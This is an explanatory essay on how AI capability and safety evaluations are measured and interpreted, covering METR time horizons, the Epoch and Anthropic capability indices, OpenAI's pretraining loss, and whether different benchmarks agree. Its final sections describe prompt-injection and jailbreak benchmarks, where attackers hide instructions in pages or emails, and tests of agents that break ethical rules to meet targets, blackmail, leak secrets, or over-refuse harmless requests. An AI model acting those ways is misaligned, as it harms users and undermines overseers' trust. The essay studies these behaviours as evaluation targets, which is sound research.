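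METR replies to concerns about the human sample that the people it times are skilled professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project, so METR recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but he thinks consistency mattered most.

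Most of the second objection doesn't affect the slope, because a consistent error in the human times leaves the slope unchanged. If METR's sample is twice as slow as the engineers a reader has in mind, every horizon is twice too long for that reader, but the doubling time is still right. The small sample also adds random error to each task's time, but this largely averages out over 228 tasks. The sample can distort the trend only if it changes with task length. That is possible, because few long tasks have measured times and stronger people may have done the harder ones. For example, in one of its original checks, METR found a similar exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified but a shorter doubling time, and it attributed the difference to the time estimates that came with that benchmark.

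The objection about realism is harder to answer, but the slope would survive if real work were always ten times as hard for models as METR's tasks of the same length. There is some evidence for this kind of stability. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, even where the horizons were very different. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

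In a reply to readers of Transformer, which published an edited version of the essay, Witkin argues that this isn't independent support, because many of the human times in those other domains are annotators' guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them.

Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks could directly affect the slope of the trend. Developers can use any task with an automatic scorer for this training, and they do so on a large scale. Kwa acknowledges that to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments, and that this is difficult. If such training improves models faster on tasks with clear scores than on other work, their advantage on METR's tasks over real ones grows with every generation, which makes it a differential error.

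METR's tasks may overstate how long a task the best models can complete in ordinary work. If the factor by which they overstate it has grown fourfold in the past 16 months, two of the four doublings in that period are an effect of the tasks, and the doubling time for ordinary work is eight months instead of four. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary based on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If that is right, METR's slope can be accurate for its own tasks and still be too steep for most of the work that people want to forecast.

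## Can evaluations show how big an advance is, or whether progress is speeding up?

The time horizons of the best models lie close to a straight line on METR's usual chart, which counts in doublings. Plotted in ordinary hours, they form a curve that stays near zero for years and then rises steeply. Both charts put the models in the same order, but the choice of scale affects how large each advance looks and whether progress seems to be speeding up. Suppose the horizon grows from one hour to two, four and eight in successive years. Progress looks steady if we count doublings, because there is one every year, but it seems to accelerate if we count hours, because the yearly gain rises from one to two to four.

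Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say which picture is right, because no measure of AI capability has equal units.

### Why order survives and size does not

Lewis separates two steps in inferring ability from a test result. A mark on a maths test is evidence of how well a pupil answers questions of that kind, which in turn is evidence of how good the pupil is at maths. Both steps can be imprecise and still support a ranking. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 and Ben gets 4, Ann is probably better at maths. How probable depends on the test's reliability and construct validity.

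A claim about the size of a difference needs far stronger assumptions. We can't conclude from these marks that Ann is 50% better at maths than Ben or, if Cara gets 3, that Ann's lead over Ben is twice Ben's lead over Cara. Both conclusions would require marks to rise in almost exact proportion to ability.

Some measures come close to this. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as exactly, but speed is only loosely related to how good someone is at football.

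Claims about rates have the same problem, because a rate is the size of a gain divided by the time it took. Someone who says the rate of progress doubled in 2024 assumes that one unit on the scale meant the same amount of ability before and after. Celsius degrees are equal units of temperature in this sense. A claim such as "twice as capable" also needs a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

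The value of an extra point on a raw benchmark score depends on what the system is used for. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could be transformative, and raising it further would matter less. Elo ratings, which chess players and some AI leaderboards use, have equal units, since a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning at any level. But those units measure only the chance of winning. The best chess programs never lose to a human, which implies an infinite Elo lead, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

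### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts about 200 models on one scale, using their scores on about 50 benchmarks. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, so a plain average would not work. The index instead relies on an equation from the study of human tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- score is the model's result on the benchmark, from 0 to 1.
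- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a high α separates models of similar ability well.
- σ is the logistic function, the same curve that METR uses for time horizons.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so Epoch AI could rescale the index and move GPT-5 from 2.7 to 150 without losing any information.

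The choice of curve matters more, because it determines how large each step is. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. The table compares these steps with those a straight line would give. Both columns are scaled so that the first step equals 1.

| Rise in score | Gain in capability with the logistic curve | Gain in capability with a straight line |
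|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The last step is almost as large as the one before it on the logistic curve, but only about a quarter as large on the straight line. The data do not show which is right, because the two fit almost equally well. In a comparison that Lewis cites from the paper on the index, the logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and the straight line, with a floor and ceiling, had an R² of 0.868.

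The choice matters less for the whole index than for a single benchmark, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark may be in the middle range of another. Lewis considers the effect relatively minor. It can change the gaps between neighbouring models but changes the overall pattern little.

He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Suppose models improve more and more slowly, while benchmark designers write tests that detect ever smaller differences. Scores could then keep rising as fast as before. The equation can distinguish this from steady progress only because it uses the same curve shape for every benchmark. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Education researchers have a similar problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale.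 Whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they go through school depends on how the researchers join the tests.

Epoch could avoid part of the problem by using only benchmarks with the same α. Each one-unit increase in C would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. But C would still measure success on benchmark questions, and inferring general capability from that would be as uncertain as before.

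### A straight line and an exponential

The ECI of the leading models rises fairly linearly with release date, while their time horizon in hours rises exponentially. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. The logarithm of the horizon correlates well with both the ECI and the share of METR's tasks that a model solves. Each additional 6 percentage points in that share corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A model that solves 70% of the tasks therefore has about ten times the horizon of one that solves 50%, though few people would call it ten times as capable.

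A model's time horizon in minutes does not measure its capability directly. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. If minutes did measure capability directly, the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is only 293 minutes above zero. Measured in doublings, that gain is 1.3, compared with about 9.2 for the rise to Opus 4.5 from GPT-3.5, whose horizon Lee puts at about 30 seconds.

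Lewis concedes that the example may be a "cheap shot", since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step is only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But better data would not fix the problem, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more than its previous total. By the same reasoning, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all the progress before it. Dividing every horizon by ten, to allow for unrealistically easy tasks, would not help either, because it shrinks every step by the same factor.

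People also disagree about the size of the steps between GPT generations. Many were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the later step was possibly twice as large on an early version of Epoch's index, and about 30 times as large in hours of time horizon.

Lewis suggests that time horizons grow so quickly because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. For example, on the same tasks from METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it timed. That does not make them ten times as capable, especially since they already knew the code. If Lewis is right about human times, steady gains in ability would be enough to make the time horizon rise exponentially.

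Someone who cares about economic value could defend measuring progress in hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis grants part of this, but he thinks the link between a longer horizon and more useful work is too loose to make hours a scale with equal units. He does not rule out researchers eventually finding a proper scale. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers also gave inconsistent sizes for a degree, until repeated improvements in theory and instruments resolved the discrepancy.

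Until then, claims about dates are safer than claims about size, because changing a chart's scale changes how high the points sit but not their dates. If one company's best model reaches in June the level that a rival's model reached in January, the company is five months behind on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. A forecast that models will pass a named test by 2028 will also turn out right or wrong whatever the scale, although the extrapolation behind it depends on the scale.

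### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A sudden bend in a trend is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale than a gradual curve. Stretching the scale smoothly can turn a straight line into an exponential, but it cannot produce a sharp break at one date. A sharp break means that either the models or the tests changed abruptly, and in 2024 both did.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later results.

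On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. The result held under four ways of preparing the data, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

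Lewis replies that the measures may share a distortion. Around the time reasoning models appeared, benchmark designers released many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These tests suit reasoning models and separate similar models more sharply. In Lewis's analysis of the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones on average.

METR's task set has a similar join. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer tasks. The horizon starts to grow faster at about the point where models move from the first group to the second. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because models have more chances to make errors. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time, while a model at 98%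 completes it about 36% of the time. The join could also explain why crediting Opus 4.6 with success on all the short tasks lowers its horizon.

More discriminating benchmarks should not by themselves make the ECI accelerate, because the equation corrects for discrimination (α). If α doubles, the same rise in score counts as half the gain in capability. The acceleration is an artefact only if the estimates of α are wrong or the new benchmarks tilt the index towards the skills in which reasoning models are strongest. Lewis finds the tilt plausible but calls the evidence "far from conclusive". Progress could have sped up at the same time as the benchmarks became more discriminating. Older benchmarks may also look less discriminating only because most models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling.

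WeirdML's steady trend does not settle the matter. It fits Lewis's account, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join, but it also fits Epoch's suggestion that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. There is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a bend in the trend would be hard to detect.

Comparing companies is more informative. If the new tests had only stretched the scale above a certain level, every company's models would seem to improve faster once they reached that level. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 bend in the ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such bend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

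By then, Anthropic's models were already well above the level at which OpenAI's had sped up. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, GPT-4o scores 127 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scores 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This counts against a simple stretch, although the data for any one company are sparse. A tilt is still possible, because tests that reward reasoning would raise the scores of whichever company first trained heavily for it.

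The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a tilt towards maths and programming could produce the bend only if reasoning models really were unusually good at both, which is a real advance. Epoch also warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in those two fields, where programs can check the answers, and that other abilities may not have sped up. So there is good evidence that AI improved unusually fast at maths and programming once reasoning models arrived. Showing that AI in general began to improve two or three times as fast would require both equal units and a wider range of tasks.

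### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In 2026 the question became whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

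Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it says the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and that METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models.

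METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but it is very uncertain about that figure. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

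Others have interpreted the published scores differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart by model family and finds that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one to project into the future. nostalgebraist questions whether the bend is anything other than the 2024 reasoning speed-up, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. If that is all it is, more of the acceleration comes from Anthropic catching up and less from AI assistance. METR also notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is.

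On all these readings, AECI scores rose faster. Whether capability also rose faster depends on how much ability a point represents. The acceleration disappears if a point above the October 2025 level represents only 53% as much ability as a point below it (1 divided by the estimated speedup of 1.9). If the speedup is at the lower end of its confidence interval, the acceleration disappears at 67%. The index alone can't rule this out, because its units come from the assumed curve.

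AECI could also understate progress. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, METR lists evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's team disagrees considerably about how to interpret the evidence, according to the same summary.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can be measured without benchmark tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own held-out code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and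 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A switch to new tests is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI reports all the models on one dataset. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports some concern that a change in how text is divided into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, affected the early figures, but that change happened well before 2026.

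The factor of seven still does not mean models are improving seven times as fast. Part of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI does not know how large that part is, but suppose it is 0.6. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 then removes a third of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of what remains. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as the loss nears its unavoidable minimum. For this reason alone, the factor of seven could be too low.

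On the other hand, loss leaves out everything that models learn after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and compared loss with AECI. IT之家 gives the figures for four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
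| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on AECI, because reinforcement learning after pretraining made o1 and o3 much more capable. The loss therefore misses most of OpenAI's progress in that period, and the slow early rate makes the later rate look more dramatic. Loss and AECI measure different things and even rank the models differently, with GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 on loss but behind it on AECI. Rescaling can't reconcile the two measures, because it never changes the order.

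The cause of the faster fall is also uncertain. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though AI has contributed to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026) likewise argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall may be temporary catching up, and extrapolating it would overstate future progress.

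### What the companies' figures support together

Anthropic's AECI scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster around February 2026. Each measure covers several years of the company's models. These figures support the claim that models at both companies kept improving through 2026, and that the pace changed markedly on each measure. They do not establish that the whole industry sped up, or that AI assistance was the main reason for either change.

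The multiples depend on the choice of scale. The 1.9 is a ratio of AECI points per year and the 7.1 is a ratio of falls in loss per year, so averaging them would be meaningless, and neither measures how much faster AI in general is improving. A finding of steady progress on such an index would also depend on its units, since equal steps might represent growing or shrinking gains in ability. Someone who needs to know how fast a particular danger or benefit is approaching can avoid much of this problem by choosing a fixed task, such as taking over a defended network without help, and recording when each company's models first complete it.

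## Do different benchmarks agree, and does agreement make a finding firmer?

Anthropic's capability index and OpenAI's pretraining loss are very different measures, yet progress on both sped up within a few months. People tend to trust a finding more when unrelated methods lead to it. But methods can also agree because they all go wrong in the same way, so whether the extra trust is justified depends on why they agree.

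### When agreement counts as evidence

The ecologist Richard Levins gave the idea its best-known form in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every mathematical model of nature must simplify, so a surprising result may come from the simplification. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and trusting the results that all of them produce.

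The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this to measurements and experiments in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). A standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin had listed about a dozen ways to estimate it, from the jitter of particles in water to the blue of the sky, and they gave similar answers. An error in the theory of how particles jitter could not have produced the same wrong number in a calculation based on the color of the sky.

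Wimsatt argued that agreement between methods makes a finding firmer only if the methods fail independently. He called agreement without that independence pseudo-robustness, and gave an example from evolutionary biology. Many mathematical models of group selection had concluded that it rarely matters, but they shared several simplifying assumptions that were unfavourable to it.

Two benchmarks can agree more often yet provide less evidence if they share the same errors. Suppose each benchmark ranks the worse of two models first 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the winner 68% of the time, and are wrong in only about 6% of those cases. If they always err together, they agree every time but are wrong 20% of the time, as often as one benchmark alone.

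In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued against Levins that agreement among false descriptions proves nothing about the world. The objection is less serious for AI evaluations, because each one adds new observations of what models do. But agreement still shows only that a finding holds across the methods someone has tried.

### How much five methods are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent evidence a set of methods provides. If k methods are equally precise and each pair has errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

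k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

methods with unrelated errors. The reason is that the average of the k methods has an error variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single method. With five methods and an error correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Five unrelated methods would cut the standard error by 55%, but these five cut it by only 18%.

| Number of methods | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
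|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The last row is 1/ρ. Two methods with an error correlation of 0.1 provide more evidence than any number of methods with a correlation of 0.6. Someone with four multiple-choice benchmarks should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as observations of people using the model at work, before adding a fifth benchmark. Pooling benchmarks makes rankings more reliable because errors that differ between benchmarks partly cancel, but it cannot remove an error they all share.

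The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, not their scores. Two excellent benchmarks would rank models almost identically because both would be right. Estimating ρ requires cases where the truth is known. For example, suppose two automated graders each misjudge 10% of a set of answers that experts have checked. If their errors were unrelated, both would misjudge 1% of the answers. If both misjudge 6.4%, the correlation is 0.6. Few evaluators publish such figures for whole benchmarks, so in practice people have to guess ρ from what the benchmarks share, such as a scaffold, a grader, a question format, or public tasks that models may have seen in training.

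An error is most dangerous to a ranking when it affects some models more than others and all the benchmarks share it, as when they all use a grader that favours one company's models.

### Agreeing on the right things

Psychologists faced a related problem in the 1950s. Two questionnaires on anxiety might agree because both measure anxiety, or because some people tick "yes" to everything. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations.

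Measures of one trait should agree even when their methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). The strictest test is whether they agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. Suppose researchers test models for reasoning and for refusal of harmful requests, using a multiple-choice test and a free-response test for each. If the two refusal tests correlate at 0.6 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.2, the refusal tests are probably measuring something about refusal. If the figures are reversed, the format affects the models' ranking more than the trait does.

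### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues adapted this test to AI in September 2026. They used 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families, including small open models and large commercial ones. Of the benchmarks, 17 cover four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy.

Campbell and Fiske's method works best with one measure that researchers already trust, and AI has few of those. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims and checked whether the benchmarks in each group rank the models alike.

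The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four could no longer separate good models from average ones. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed a required answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer in a single word, but 52 of its questions had a two-word answer, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

On the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked the models in similar orders. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The pattern was the same for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

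Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, either from one ability value per model or from a separate value for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as Ge and colleagues did for programming agents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate values should hardly help. The gain from using separate values was:

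| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

The first two rows show a failure of discriminant validity. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agree as closely as two benchmarks with the same label, so they appear to measure one general ability. Agreement between them is evidence that model A is more capable than model B, but not that A is better at reasoning in particular. A company that describes its model as strong in reasoning but weaker in knowledge needs more than two such scores to support that claim.

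Some of the agreement about general ability probably comes from how widely the models differ, since the open ones range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

The last row shows benchmarks working as intended. Designers created over-refusal tests because a model can do well on refusal tests by refusing everything, including harmless questions. Models that scored higher on refusal tests tended to score lower on over-refusal tests, and no single quantity could describe performance on both.

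### When the format matters more than the concept

Several benchmarks measure both gender bias and racial bias. If they measured both well, a model's rank for gender bias should be similar across benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rank for gender bias was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. Something about how each benchmark poses and scores its questions affected the ranks more than whether the questions were about gender or race.

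They then tried to separate the effects of format and concept across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a language model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into just two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

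The comparison for bias is the stronger evidence of the two. In the study, language models grade only tests of refusal and over-refusal, so a benchmark's format largely coincides with the concept it tests. Separating format from concept depends heavily on one exception, a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions called SGBench-mcq. It grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the other refusal tests.

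Three refusal benchmarks that all use language models as graders may provide little more evidence than one. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and a manual review of transcripts would be more convincing.

### Four agent benchmarks and twelve models

The benchmarks in that study all consist of single questions and answers. Agents can do more damage because they act, and Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogue 40 benchmarks for unsafe agent behaviour. They also ran 12 models on four of them:

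- AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.
- ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order. For m benchmarks and n models, W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. For the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). They conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory conclusions about which models are safe.

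A W of 0.10 is oddly low, since four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25. It suggests that some of the rankings run in opposite directions, apparently because of AgentDojo. The table gives the published rates of unsafe behaviour for six of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
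| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Other results make it hard to believe Li and colleagues' explanation for the 100% rates, which is that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. Attacks succeeded against the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 7 to 9% of the time, according to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time against seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

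The attack success rates in the column are probably inverted. Li and colleagues calculated them as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" result. But *SPA* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes that result as reporting that the attacker's goal succeeded. If so, 1 minus security is the share of attacks that failed. The mistake would be easy to make because Inspect Evals defines security, in a single line, both as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate.

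Reversing the column changes the conclusion. W, calculated from the rounded scores, is 0.15 to 0.19 with the column as published, depending on how one treats ties, and 0.45 to 0.56 with it reversed. Chance alone would produce values that high about 1 to 6% of the time. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, becomes +0.53.

That is still weak evidence of agreement. About half of it comes from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark. InjecAgent adds no other evidence, because the other ten models all scored zero on it. Without Grok, chance would produce this much agreement among the three remaining benchmarks nearly one time in five. AgentHarm also had only 50 tasks per model, so the difference between 4% and 10% is three tasks.

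The claim that these benchmarks have nothing in common is therefore not robust, because one plausible correction overturns it. The benchmarks may well agree about a model that is unsafe in many ways and disagree about other models.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited a similar set of benchmarks in July, with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge on many of the models, but AgentDojo on only five. In R-Judge, unlike the others, the model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe, rather than acting itself.

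Across 18 models, the ranking for recognising harmless records on R-Judge had almost no correlation with the ranking on AgentHarm (+0.02). An earlier comparison of seven models had suggested a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless records did worse on AgentHarm (−0.64).

Chance can easily produce a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. If two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models, so −0.64 is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the +0.02 is imprecise. Leaving out one company's models at a time gives values between −0.22 and +0.39.

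The audit also found a fault in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, a judge that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

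The choice of score also affects what R-Judge seems to measure. When models are ranked by F1, their ranking correlates at +0.76 with their ranking on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation is only +0.16 when they are ranked by the share of harmless records they recognise as harmless. Someone could therefore use the same answers to argue either that R-Judge mainly measures general capability or that it does not.

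AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge as harmless, has the best score among the 18 models (0.89). It may have refused the harmful tasks or been unable to do them.

### Poor tests, or several kinds of safety?

One of the two main explanations for the disagreement is that the safety benchmarks are poor. The faults in R-Judge and AgentHarm support this, as does the influence of format on bias scores. Inconsistent definitions make the problem worse, since two results can disagree because they count different things under similar names. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that papers describe quite different events as attack success. One measure counts an attack as successful when a malicious record enters the agent's memory, even if the agent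 never acts on it, while another counts a success if any of several versions of the attack works.

The other reading is that "safety" covers several separate properties, and that good tests of separate properties ought to disagree. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. These signs need not be correlated, so a low correlation between two of them would not mean that one had been measured badly.

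Random error probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement in the July audit. Wang and colleagues split each of the three main benchmarks into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. After a standard adjustment for the halves being shorter than the full benchmarks, the correlations were 0.96 or higher. Each benchmark therefore ranks the models very consistently, even though its ranking differs from those of the other two.

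The two readings predict different results when two tests target the same narrow behaviour. The tests should still disagree if they are merely poor, but agree if safety is several properties. One good case comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they disguised with three known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Both tests measure whether a model helps with something harmful, but AgentHarm uses multi-step tasks with tools and StrongREJECT uses a chat. After they corrected for the models' scores on two knowledge tests, the two rankings of 19 models correlated at +0.72.

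The other safety scores showed no clear correlation with jailbreak resistance (+0.21 for InjecAgent and −0.11 for R-Judge). AgentHarm scores correlated only weakly with whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (+0.13). This is roughly the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for, in which measures of one concept agree with each other but not much with measures of other concepts.

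But the correlation is uncertain. Its 95% interval, which accounts for similarities between models from the same company, runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero. Both tests also used OpenAI graders, so they might share grading errors, but replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the correlation only to +0.67.

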